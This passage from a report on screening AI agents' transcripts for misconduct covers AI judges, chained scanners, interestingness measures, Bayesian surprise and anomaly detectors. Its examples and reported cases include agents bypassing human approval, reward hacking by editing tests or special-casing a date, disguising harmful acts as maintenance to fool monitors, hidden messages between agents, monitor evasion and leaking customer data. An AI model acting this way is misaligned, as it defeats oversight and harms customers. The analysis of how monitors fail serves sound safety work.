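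*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined AI judges' explanations as well as their verdicts. Three judges, each an open-weight model or a particular setting of one, checked the work of customer-service and coding agents for errors, one step at a time. Experienced data scientists then assessed 1,131 of the judges' flags. They found that 555 located a real error and explained it correctly, 289 located a real error but explained it badly, and 287 should not have been raised.

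Three-quarters of the flags were in the right place, but a third of those had a poor explanation. A hurried reviewer who checks only the explanation could dismiss a real fault. More computing effort reduced errors. When one model, GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned at length, 16% of its flags were wrong, compared with 41% when it reasoned briefly.

These figures measure precision on ordinary mistakes, which were common, and would not apply to rare misconduct. The annotators read only runs in which a judge had flagged something, so *Counsel* can't show how many errors the judges missed. The annotators also had to see each flag to assess it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

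### Two scanners in a row

An organisation can run a cheap scanner on every transcript and a more careful one on those it flags. Zhang's team did something like this while refining its rubrics. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, then GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics.

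If a transcript has to pass both scanners to reach a person, the recall of the chain is

$$r_{\text{chain}} = r_1 \times r_{2|1}$$

where $r_1$ is the first scanner's recall and $r_{2|1}$ is the share of the bad transcripts it flags that the second scanner flags too. If the two scanners' errors are independent, $r_{2|1}$ is simply the second scanner's ordinary recall. False alarm rates multiply in the same way.

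Suppose the hypothetical organisation keeps its scanner with 98% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and adds a second with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. If their errors are independent, the week looks like this:

| | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first scanner | 98 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Flagged by both | 88 | 500 | 15% |

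The reviewers can read all 588 remaining transcripts and find 88 bad ones, compared with about ten with only the first scanner. The second scanner discards ten bad transcripts, which is a small loss given that it also removes about 9,500 harmless ones.

But the two scanners' errors probably aren't independent. Harmless transcripts reach the second scanner only if the first flagged them, and the second may well flag many of the same ones, such as authorised security tests. If it flags 30% of them instead of 5%, about 3,000 false alarms remain. The reviewers can then read only a third of the flags and will find about 28 bad transcripts. The organisation should therefore test the second scanner on transcripts that the first has flagged, not on a general sample.

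Shared misses are harder to notice. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 bad transcripts, the agent describes a harmful act as routine maintenance and both models accept the description, much as METR's analysis agents sometimes did. If the test set contained no such cases, the measured recalls would still be 98% and 90%, and multiplying them would give an expected 88 finds, but the chain would find about 53.

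If the test set did include those cases, the product of the scanners' recalls would be too low instead. If two scanners each catch the same 60 of 100 cases, multiplying their recalls gives 36%, but the chain would catch all 60. The organisation might then try to recover the other 40 by flagging a transcript when either scanner objects. If their misses were independent, only 16 cases would still slip through, but because both scanners miss the same cases, all 40 would.

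Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI graders sometimes favour outputs from models similar to themselves, although Pisupati and colleagues found no significant bias of this kind in their judges. Models from different companies could still make the same mistake if they read the same misleading text with the same rubric.

### A flag rate is not a misconduct rate

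It is tempting to treat the share of transcripts that a scanner flags as the share that are bad. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, the flag rate *p* is

$$p = br + (1-b)f$$

The organisation's first scanner flags 1.01% of transcripts, about a hundred times the true rate of misconduct. If misconduct doubled from 100 transcripts to 200, the number of flags would rise from 10,097 to 10,194, less than 1%. A busy week of legitimate security work could easily cause a bigger change.

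Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the base rate:

$$b = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

This works only if the organisation knows the false alarm rate, *f*, very accurately. If it believed *f* was 0.9% when it was really 1%, it would estimate about 1,130 bad transcripts instead of 100. For a behaviour found in 2% of transcripts, the same mistake would produce an estimate of 2.1%, which is close enough for most purposes.

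Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are a poor fit where someone must catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. Their conclusion about estimation seems right for common behaviour but wrong for very rare behaviour.

Even correct flags may reflect how the transcripts were collected as much as how the agents behave. In Zhang's public sessions, one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that agents could break. Many other sessions had no review to evade. METR likewise warns against treating the share of MALT runs with a given label as a base rate, because its staff did not choose runs for review at random.

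### Why AI labels can't validate an AI scanner alone

To save time, a team might have a stronger model label the test set instead of people. But if that model and the scanner both miss the same 20 of 100 bad transcripts, and the scanner finds the other 80, its recall will appear perfect when it is actually 80%. If the labelling model had made o4-mini's mistake about the altered clock, the test would have counted that mistake as a correct answer.

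Wrong labels can also distort the false alarm rate. Besides the runs that people checked, MALT contains 8,229 that METR presumes harmless, and METR estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect scanner would flag those roughly 490 mislabeled runs and appear to have a 6% false alarm rate. METR therefore reported its monitors' results only on the runs that people had reviewed.

*Lies We Can See* compares its AI judge with human annotators on 48 logs, then argues that the judge can stand in for them at scale. Checking the judge against people first is reasonable, but the comparison supports using it only for behaviour that those logs contained often enough to test.

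AI labels can still help people choose which transcripts to label. Dubois and colleagues recommend running several kinds of scanner and having people read the cases on which they disagree. This won't reveal problems that all the scanners miss, so people also need to label some transcripts that no scanner flagged, and many of them if the behaviour is rare. Zhang's team tried its rubrics on 100 random sessions, which at a rate of about 2% would contain around two severe cases of each behaviour. A sample that size can expose a scanner that flags far too much, but it contains far too few severe cases to measure how many the scanner misses.

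## What makes a record interesting or surprising?

A scanner can flag ten times as many transcripts as reviewers can read, and its scores may be too coarse to rank them. Data mining researchers had a similar problem in the 1990s, when their algorithms found more patterns than analysts could read. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, called this a "glut of patterns" and noted that most were of no interest to the user. In one hospital project, medical experts found fewer than 1% of the rules interesting, according to Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005), in *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest*.

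Many of the useless patterns were true, such as Carvalho and colleagues' example of a rule that if a patient is pregnant, the patient is female. Data miners therefore developed interestingness measures, which are formulas that score how much a pattern deserves a person's attention. A pattern here is a regularity across many records, whereas triage means picking individual transcripts. The measures can still help, because an interesting pattern points reviewers to a group of transcripts, and some of the formulas can also score a single one.

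### Nine criteria for an interesting pattern

Geng and Hamilton (2006) surveyed the measures that data miners had proposed and sorted the ideas behind them into nine criteria. The definitions below follow the University of Regina's notes on the survey, and the examples apply them to transcripts.

| Criterion | Type | A pattern meets it if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Objective | it has few conditions | Agents that edit tests pass more often |
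| Generality | Objective | it covers a large share of the records | Half of all runs end with a summary for the user |
| Reliability | Objective | it holds in most cases where it applies | 80% of runs that edit a test file pass |
| Peculiarity | Objective | it lies far from the other patterns | A few runs create folders with very long names |
| Diversity | Objective | its parts differ greatly from each other | Two of fifty tasks account for nearly all failures |
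| Novelty | Subjective | the analyst did not know it and could not infer it | Agents use a software cache as a message board |
| Surprisingness | Subjective | it contradicts what the analyst believed | An agent in an offline exercise publishes a package online |
| Utility | Semantic | it helps the analyst reach a goal | Runs that delete databases, for a team that protects customer data |
| Actionability | Semantic | it helps the analyst decide what to do | All the failures come from one faulty tool |

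Objective criteria depend only on the data. Subjective criteria also depend on what the analyst knows or believes, and semantic criteria depend on what the data mean for the analyst's goals. Objective criteria are the easiest to compute because they require no information about the analyst. Novelty is much harder to compute because no data-mining system holds everything the analyst knows. A system may use the patterns it has already found as a stand-in for that knowledge.

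Silberschatz and Tuzhilin had earlier picked out unexpectedness and actionability, and used student course evaluations to show that a pattern can have one without the other. If only 8% of students in a course return the form, when 60% to 90% normally do, the head of department will be surprised but can't do much about it. If a professor with excellent ratings gets them again, nobody is surprised, but the head can now nominate the professor for a teaching award without reservations.

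They believed that most unexpected patterns are actionable and most actionable ones are unexpected, which seems doubtful for agent transcripts. When an agent deletes a customer's database for the fifth time in a week, the reviewers may expect it, but they still have to restore the data.

### What support, confidence and lift measure

Objective measures can be calculated from counts alone. Suppose an analyst has transcripts of 10,000 coding runs. The agent edits a test file in 200 runs, the tests pass in 4,000, and both happen in 160. The analyst wants to score the rule that if an agent edits a test file, the run passes.

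Support is the share of all transcripts that fit the whole rule, here 160 in 10,000, or 1.6%. Confidence is the share of the test-editing runs that pass, 160 in 200, or 80%. Lift compares that figure with the pass rate of all runs:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{edits and passes})}{P(\text{edits})\,P(\text{passes})} = \frac{0.016}{0.02 \times 0.4} = 2$$

Runs that edit a test file are twice as likely to pass as runs in general, a lift of 2. If editing a test file and passing were unrelated, the lift would be 1.

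These numbers don't show why the agents edited the test files. Some users ask for new tests, and an agent that understands its task well may both update the tests and pass them. Other agents may have deleted a test they couldn't pass. The scores would be the same whether the 160 transcripts contained 150 cheats or none. The scores also don't help a reviewer choose among the 160. The agent that wrote a special rule for 29 February 2028 into a billing program never touched a test file, so its transcript would be among the 3,840 other passing runs.

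Different measures can also put patterns in opposite orders. In the table, the analyst scores two more rules on the same 10,000 transcripts.

| The agent | Transcripts | Of which pass | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests before finishing | 5,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Edits a test file | 200 | 160 | 1.6% | 80% | 2 |
| Turns off logging | 5 | 5 | 0.05% | 100% | 2.5 |

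The first pattern is the most interesting and the last is the least when they are ranked by support, but the order reverses when they are ranked by confidence or lift. Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2002) compared 21 measures and found that many give conflicting information about the same pattern. Each measure had properties that made it useful in some fields but not others.

Part of the conflict arises because records unrelated to the pattern affect some measures. Suppose the analyst adds 10,000 failed runs in which no agent edited a test file. The rule's confidence stays at 80%, but its support falls to 0.8%. Its lift doubles to 4 because the overall pass rate has dropped from 40% to 20%, even though the agents that edit tests behave exactly as before. Lift therefore lacks one of the five properties that Tan and colleagues proposed for comparing measures, which is that adding such records should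 have no effect. An organisation that tracked lift weekly could mistake a change in its customers' work for a change in its agents.

*Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis* (Tan, Kumar and Srivastava, 2004) describes two conditions under which many measures agree. One is that the counts are rescaled, and the other is that patterns with low support are discarded. Discarding those patterns is a bad idea when looking for rare misconduct. In the hypothetical organisation, the bad transcripts make up 0.01% of the total, so even a minimum support of 0.1% would remove every pattern that occurs only in them.

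The same paper offers a more useful way to choose a measure. An algorithm picks a small set of patterns, experts rank them, and the analyst adopts whichever measure's ranking comes closest to theirs. Reviewers could do this with a few dozen groups of transcripts. The resulting measure would reflect their judgement of the behaviour in those groups, but it may not extend to kinds of misconduct they have never seen.

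### Do the scores match what people find interesting?

According to Carvalho and colleagues, most studies of objective measures never showed the patterns to a user. *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis* (2004), by Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues, was an exception. They mined rules from hepatitis patients' records and compared about 40 measures with a medical expert's judgement of how interesting the rules were. The group's medical experiments suggested that some measures could partly predict the expert's interest. The measures also complemented each other, so the group recommended combining them. But the hepatitis test used only one data set.

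Carvalho and colleagues tested 11 measures on eight Brazilian data sets, which included intensive-care records, census data and students' exam results. Five algorithms produced between 232 and 20,253 rules per data set. The team ranked the rules by each measure, averaged the ranks, and showed nine rules (the top three, three from the middle and the bottom three) to one expert per data set. The expert scored each rule 1 if it was already known, 2 if it added a little to knowledge and 3 if it was truly new.

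The researchers counted a correlation of at least 0.6 between a measure's ranking and the expert's scores as strong. Of the 88 correlations, 31 (35%) were strong, and no measure was clearly best. The results depended heavily on the data set. In three data sets, all about students, 26 of the 33 correlations were strong. In each of the other five, only one of the 11 measures had a strong correlation, and it was usually a different one.

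With only nine rules, a measure unrelated to the expert's interest would show a strong correlation by chance about 4% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce two or three strong correlations among the 55 in those five data sets, and the study found five. One of the five was a perfect correlation based on only two rules, because the researchers could not calculate the measure for the other seven. So outside the student data, the measures did little better than chance. Choosing top, middle and bottom rules should also have made strong correlations easier to get than among the similar, high-scoring items a reviewer usually has to choose between.

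The Attribute Surprisingness measure had the worst average rank. It gives a high score to a rule built from attributes that are poor predictors of the outcome on their own, on the theory that users already know which attributes matter. In three data sets, the experts tended to find its high-scoring rules less interesting than the others.

The measures did badly, which isn't surprising, because the experts' scores depended on what the experts already knew and the measures had no information about that.

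### Scoring a pattern against what the analyst expects

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin proposed measuring how interesting a pattern is by how much it changes a user's beliefs. Each belief has a probability, and a pattern's score is the sum of the proportional changes it causes. In their example, someone is 85% sure that students generally rate instructors above courses. A new report that fits this belief raises the probability to 89%, while a report showing the opposite lowers it to 79%. The second report is therefore more interesting, though the first is still somewhat interesting.

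They treat some beliefs as fixed. If a report shows more students returning forms than are registered for the course, the user should keep believing that this is impossible and conclude that the data are wrong. This is risky advice for anyone reading transcripts. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, the prompt said that the model had no internet access, but it did. Someone who treated the prompt's claim as a fixed belief would have blamed faulty logging for a transcript full of outside connections. Such a contradiction is worth reviewing whether the belief or the record is wrong.

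De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, objects that this approach handles each belief separately. His own method combines all of the analyst's expectations in one probability distribution over the data sets that the analyst might see. Each expectation is a statement about an average, such as "40% of runs pass". Many distributions will satisfy a handful of such statements, and De Bie chooses the one with the greatest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability as evenly as the statements allow:

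$$\max_P \; -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x P(x)\,f_i(x) = d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here *x* is a possible data set, *f<sub>i</sub>* is a property of it, such as its pass rate, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the value that the analyst expects. The probabilities must also add up to 1. Any other distribution that fits would bring in assumptions that the analyst never made. The solution always has the form

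$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

where a program adjusts the weights *λ<sub>i</sub>* until all the expectations hold, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the analyst of the 10,000 coding transcripts expects 2% of runs to edit a test file and 40% to pass, and has no view about how the two are related. The maximum entropy model then treats them as independent and predicts that about 80 transcripts will do both. In fact 160 do. Under the model, the chance of 160 or more is about one in 600 trillion.

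De Bie scores this improbability by its self-information, the negative logarithm of the probability, which is about 49 bits here. He also considers the effort of describing the pattern, and regards the ratio of self-information to description length as particularly promising. If the rule about test files takes 20 bits to state, its ratio is about 2.5. A rule with six conditions might carry 70 bits of information but take 60 bits to state, for a ratio of about 1.2, so the analyst should see the simpler rule first.

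A pattern should no longer count as surprising once the analyst has seen it. De Bie describes how to add a pattern to the model as a further constraint, and an organisation could do this after each finding. Once the model includes the fact that 1.6% of runs both edit a test file and pass, the probability of finding 160 or more such runs in 10,000 is about one half, so the score falls from 49 bits to one. Lift would still be 2, because it doesn't take into account what the analyst has already seen.

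The method accounts only for expectations that the analyst remembers to state. An experienced engineer may already know that agents edit test files mostly in easy tasks, which they usually pass. If nobody enters that expectation, the model will report this familiar fact as a 49-bit discovery.

### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

The surprisal, or self-information, of an observation *D* is −log₂ *P*(*D*), so an observation with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Surprisal measures how improbable the observation was, but not whether anyone learned from it.

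Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), define surprise by what the observer learns. The observer starts with a probability for each of several models of the world, then updates these by Bayes' theorem after seeing the data. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

Suppose the reviewers at the hypothetical organisation think their agents either have a habit of bypassing a required human approval, and do so in 9.9% of runs, or have no such habit and do so in 0.1%. A bypass in any given run is therefore 99 times more likely if the habit exists. The reviewers initially give the habit a 1% chance of existing, and the first three transcripts they read all contain a bypass.

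| Bypass | Belief in the habit before | Belief after | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 50% | 9.0 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Second | 50% | 99% | 4.3 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Third | 99% | 99.99% | 3.4 bits | 0.01 bits |

Surprisal levels off at about 3.3 bits because a bypass is fairly uncommon even when the agents have the habit. Bayesian surprise falls almost to zero because, by the third transcript, the reviewers have almost nothing left to learn about whether the habit exists.

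Random text, by contrast, has high surprisal but no Bayesian surprise. If a broken tool fills a transcript with 1,000 characters drawn at random from 64 symbols, the surprisal of that text is 6,000 bits, far more than that of any bypass. But the text is just as improbable whether or not the agents bypass approval, so the reviewers' beliefs don't change and the Bayesian surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi make the general point that an outlier that is improbable under every model the observer considers doesn't help decide between those models. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls one version of this the "snow-screen paradox", after the random dots on an untuned television. The first dots may well change a viewer's beliefs, for instance about whether the television works, but later patterns don't.

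The result for random text depends on which models the reviewers have in mind. The folder names that OpenAI's agents used as messages would also have scored zero for reviewers who were only wondering about approvals. If the reviewers had considered that agents might be sending each other hidden messages, the names would have changed their beliefs a great deal. Bayesian surprise can find unexpected evidence for a possibility that someone has listed, but it misses evidence of one that nobody has thought of. Surprisal would have picked out the strange names, along with all the output of broken tools. Anomaly detection looks for records that are merely improbable, and it has its own difficulties.

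Itti and Baldi tested their definition by tracking the eye movements of eight people as they watched video clips, with four viewers per clip. About 72% of 10,192 gaze shifts went to places that the formula scored as more surprising than average, rising to 84% where all four viewers looked at the same spot. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best of the six measures tested. This supports Bayesian surprise as a description of what draws people's gaze. But the formula used only basic visual features, such as colour and motion, so the test has little bearing on whether surprising things are worth a careful reader's time.

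In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, however, an approximation of surprisal predicted people's ratings of how unpredictable a sequence was much better than Bayesian surprise did. The two measures usually rose and fell together within a sequence, so the difference may come from how the researchers calculated the scores. People asked whether a sound is unpredictable may also be thinking of something closer to improbability than to learning.

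For triage, the most important property of Bayesian surprise is that it fades as reviewers read similar transcripts. Suppose that 60 of the organisation's 100 bad transcripts contain the same kind of bypass, and that in each one the agent went on to delete a customer's files. A ranking that updated after every reading would put two of them near the top and the other 58 down among the harmless transcripts. This is sensible if the reviewers want to discover new kinds of misconduct, since they would learn little from another bypass of the same kind. It works badly for incident response, because the other 58 customers still need their files back. The team needs a separate rule that keeps selecting known kinds of harm even after they become familiar.

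The reviewers' beliefs can also go out of date. If developers retrain the agents to ask for approval, the old 99.99% belief no longer applies. Unless someone resets it, a bypass suggesting that the retraining failed will score almost nothing. If the reviewers return it to 1%, the next bypass will again score 2.3 bits.

A study of database users also suggests keeping several scores. *Cube Query Interestingness* (Gkitsakis, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2023) scores queries separately for relevance to the user's goals, surprise, novelty and peculiarity. In its user study, no single score dominated overall interest, though surprise and relevance seemed to matter most. Surprise became less important as a session went on, while novelty gained some importance later. The best ranking for a reviewer may therefore change as they work through a collection.

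### Whose beliefs does the score measure?

All these methods need a description of somebody's beliefs, and Carvalho and colleagues note that it takes users a lot of time to provide one. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) takes the beliefs from a language model instead. The system explores scientific data without a research question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and measures how much the result changes the model's beliefs. It then looks for further hypotheses, favouring lines of enquiry that have produced surprises.

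The system measures a belief by asking GPT-4o whether the hypothesis is true, 30 times before showing it the result and 30 times after. It represents the belief before the test as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with a mean of (1 + *k*)/(2 + *n*), where *k* is the number of "true" answers out of *n*. It then adds the answers from after the test to the same count.

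For a transcript, the hypothesis might be that an agent asks for approval before it deletes files. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before it sees the transcript and 3 times out of 30 afterwards. The belief falls from 25/32, or 78%, to 28/62, or 45%. Because the belief crossed 50%, the system counts this as a surprise and scores it by the divergence between the two distributions.

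Across 21 data sets, this search found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that surprised the model than other search methods did. The researchers also compared it with searches guided by asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject judged 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses.

| What guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
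|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Asking if it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Asking if it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Asking if it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in the model's beliefs worked far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. But the people found the results of all four searches about equally interesting and useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. Another possibility is that surprise adds little to either, at least for hypotheses of this kind. An organisation that wants its reviewers to read useful transcripts can't assume that a surprise score will find them.

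A language model may also update its beliefs badly. In a later test, GPT-4o was 96% sure that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The researchers then showed it 25 statements in favour and 25 against. This balanced evidence should have left much of the original belief in place, but the model's answers fell to 51%, as if it had never held a view. When the researchers combined the earlier and later answers by formula, they got 74%. A team that only asked a model for its opinion before and after reading a transcript could therefore see large changes from weak evidence. It might also see no change from strong evidence if the model accepted the agent's own account of events, as METR's analysis agents sometimes did.

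The original system used its earlier findings to propose new hypotheses, but didn't show them to the model when asking for its belief before each test. Nearly the same discovery could therefore count as a surprise several times. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) examined how much this mattered by showing experts in neuroscience and social science some of the system's hypotheses, along with the most similar earlier findings. The experts agreed that the earlier findings would have been informative for 30% of the surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

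The team then gave the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief. This removed 53.5% of the original surprises but added new ones equal to 16% of the original total, for a net drop of 37.5%. Some of the new surprises probably arose because the earlier findings misled the model. The researchers also warn that the method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when stronger or conflicting evidence appears.

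Even when the model takes earlier findings into account, the score measures surprise relative to the model's knowledge, which may include things the reviewers don't know and lack things they do. Agarwal and colleagues call it only a proxy for novelty to humans. In the leap-year example, a model trained on a great deal of text about reward hacking might assign a 60% probability to an agent under pressure writing a special rule to pass a test. The company, which had told the agent to fix the causes of faults, might put it at 1%. If the transcript raises both probabilities to 99%, the Bayesian surprise is 0.7 bits for the model and 6.5 bits for the company. A ranking based on the model's probabilities could leave the transcript unread because such behaviour is common knowledge among people who study AI.

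A model that lacks information about an authorised security test may also rate a transcript as surprising when the security team expected it. Giving the model the agents' instructions and permissions would reduce both kinds of error, though someone has to keep that information up to date. Surprise should also be measured against the whole team's beliefs, not one reviewer's. If two reviewers each read one bypass and don't tell each other, each will rate it as a 2.3-bit discovery, and neither will realise that the agents probably do this repeatedly.

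## Are unusual transcripts the ones that matter?

An anomaly detector ranks records by how much they differ from the rest of a collection. Unlike Bayesian surprise, it doesn't require an account of anyone's beliefs. It also doesn't require a definition of misconduct, so it might find conduct that nobody thought to look for. People who use it this way hope that serious misconduct, being rare, will also look unusual. But Das, Wong and colleagues (2016) point out in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* that many statistical outliers are of no interest and that some of the records that matter aren't outliers.

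### How a detector scores a transcript

A detector works on numbers, so a program must first turn each transcript into a list of numbers called features. Simple features include the transcript's length, the number of calls to each tool and the share of calls that fail. Counting pairs of consecutive calls, such as a search followed by a deletion, preserves some of their order. A text embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, roughly represents the transcript's topic.

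Some detectors measure how far a transcript lies from its nearest neighbours. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) instead proposed counting how many random cuts it takes to separate a record from the rest. The program picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's lowest and highest, then splits the records at that value. It repeats this on both sides until every record is alone. The cuts form a tree, and an unusual record tends to end up alone after fewer cuts. The program grows many trees and averages the number of cuts for each record.

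Suppose there are five coding runs and the only feature is the number of tool calls. Four runs made 10, 15, 20 and 25 calls. The fifth made 110, because a tool kept crashing and the agent kept retrying. The first cut falls at random between 10 and 110, so it has an 85% chance of landing above 25 and isolating the long run. The run with 20 calls has neighbours on both sides, so isolating it always takes at least two cuts.

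The average number of cuts, E[*h*], becomes a score through a formula that *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) sets out:

$$s = 2^{-E[h]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of records used to grow each tree, and *H*(*i*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i*. Dividing by *c*(*n*), which is about 2.57 for five records, makes scores from trees of different sizes comparable. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies and scores well below 0.5 indicate normal records.

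| Tool calls | Average number of cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 3.4 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 0.39 |
| 25 | 2.8 | 0.47 |
| 110 | 1.2 | 0.73 |

Suppose the run with 20 calls is the one in which the agent wrote a special rule for 29 February 2028. That run has the lowest score of the five, so reviewers going down the list would start with the crashing tool and reach the reward hacking last.

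### Harmless oddities and common misconduct

Crashes, rare file formats and unusual languages can make a harmless transcript rank higher. *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004) describes an astronomer searching a sky survey in which 0.1% of the objects are anomalies. Of those, 99% are boring things such as satellite trails and optical artefacts, and 1% deserve a closer look. In the same proportions, the hypothetical organisation's million transcripts would contain 1,000 anomalies. Reading them all would use up the review budget, and only ten would be worth reading.

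Better features help. Das and colleagues see no purely statistical solution and leave it to the detector's designer to choose features that reduce the problem. But each added feature is also another way for a harmless transcript to look unusual. With 300 unrelated features, the average harmless transcript will be in the top 1% on three of them. A small change can also be hard to detect among many ordinary values. *AegisUI* (2026) tested an isolation forest on the data that agents send to build user interfaces. The forest mostly caught records with extreme values and missed manipulative ones in which only one or two button labels had changed. A change to two lines of code in a long repair is similarly small.

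The score also fails when misconduct becomes common. Adding three runs with 100, 105 and 115 calls to the five above lowers the 110-call run's score from 0.73 to 0.49. If all four long runs are long because the agents were copying customer data, the detector now classifies that behavior as one of two normal patterns.

The way the program builds its trees determines how common conduct can be before it no longer scores as unusual. Programs often grow each tree from a random subsample of 256 records. Conduct found in 60 of a million transcripts will almost never appear twice in a subsample, so those transcripts won't lower one another's scores. Use of OpenAI's message board was more common, appearing in about 1,200 transcripts in one week, when OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 40,000 transcripts, each subsample would contain about eight from the board, and these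 would lower one another's scores.

Reviewers could avoid this problem by comparing new transcripts with an older, trusted collection instead of with each other. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trains its detectors this way, using a model's internal activity. Misconduct that spreads this week would then still look unusual, but so would every transcript of an agent working on a newly launched product. Misconduct already in the trusted collection would count as normal.

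### Tests on agents' records

Researchers now rarely use plain statistics to find unusual transcripts. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists nine studies that look for abnormal behaviour in agents' runs. Eight rely mainly on a trained model, and one uses a mixture of methods.

The broadest comparison is *MAADBench*, by Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026). They had teams of agents solve puzzles in simulated escape rooms. Every step had a known right answer, so a program could label each action as correct or wrong. They then tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions. Some detectors used features such as token counts and embeddings, while others used the raw text.

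The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples, which helped about 1.5 times as much as they do with ordinary tables of data. This suggests that misconduct will be hard to find without first collecting cases of it. Errors in long chains of reasoning and errors that caused later ones were among the hardest to detect.

Results also depended on which language model the agents used. At one step, where the agent had to find a clue among distractions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 46% of the time, while the other four models succeeded at least 97% of the time. A failure at that step is therefore ordinary for DeepSeek-R1 but very unusual for the others. An organisation that switches models would have to work out again what counts as normal.

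Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the wrong actions occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve. A team that reads only failed runs would miss all of them.

About 20% of the actions in this test were wrong, so the "anomalies" were not rare. That probably makes detectors without labels look worse than they would on conduct found in one transcript in 10,000. But a wrong answer to a puzzle is much simpler than misconduct, and the agents weren't hiding it.

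Two other tests favour detectors trained on agents' runs. *TrajAD* (2026) made faulty runs by altering good ones and completing them from the altered point. General-purpose language models had trouble telling faulty runs from good ones, and a specially trained detector did better. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 for a small neural network on synthetic data, against up to 0.95 for AI judges. It also found that isolation forests missed differences in meaning. The network took 32 milliseconds per check and the judges took 556 to 734. That speed matters for stopping an action before it happens, but not for choosing which transcripts people review each week. Neither result shows how many false alarms the detectors would raise on real traffic, where faulty runs might be far rarer.

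### Learning from reviewers' verdicts

A detector can use what reviewers learn from each transcript to reorder the ones they haven't read. Pelleg and Moore's program sorted records into groups, had an expert classify a batch of them, and then refitted the groups. Their best method selected the records that fitted worst in each group. A small cluster of strange records may look ordinary against the whole collection but still stand out within its assigned group.

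In a sky survey of 1.4 million objects, the smallest class had 24 members. With one selection method, an expert would have had to label only 250 objects before seeing one of them, compared with about 58,000 on average if picking at random. *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) describes a later method that needed only a fraction as many labels. Both studies aimed to show the expert one example of each class, which suits a team looking for new kinds of misconduct.

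Das and colleagues wanted to find as many interesting records as possible while having an expert read only a fixed number. Their detector combined many crude detectors, each built on a random mixture of features, and gave them equal weight at first. After each verdict, it adjusted the weights so that records the expert had called interesting would score near the top and those the expert had called uninteresting would not. On every data set they tried, it found more interesting records than the same detector without feedback. It could learn even when every verdict so far had been "not interesting", which is usual at the start of a search for something rare.

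*Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2018) presents a much simpler update for isolation forests. Every branch of every tree starts with a weight of 1, and a record's score in each tree is the sum of the weights on its path. The reviewer sees the record with the lowest average score first. If the reviewer calls it harmless, the program adds 1 to each weight on its paths. If the reviewer calls it interesting, the program subtracts 1 from each and counts any negative weight as zero.

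A single tree with six runs shows the effect. The first cut separates A and B, two long runs with crashing tools, from the other four. The next cut separates A from B. Among the other four, a cut on the amount of data uploaded isolates C, which sent customer data to an outside server. Further cuts separate D, E and F, which are ordinary.

| Run | Cost at the start | After the reviewer calls A harmless | After the reviewer calls C misconduct |
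|---|---|---|---|
| A (crashing tool) | 2 | already read | already read |
| B (crashing tool) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C (sent out customer data) | 2 | 2 | already read |
| D (ordinary) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| E and F (ordinary) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

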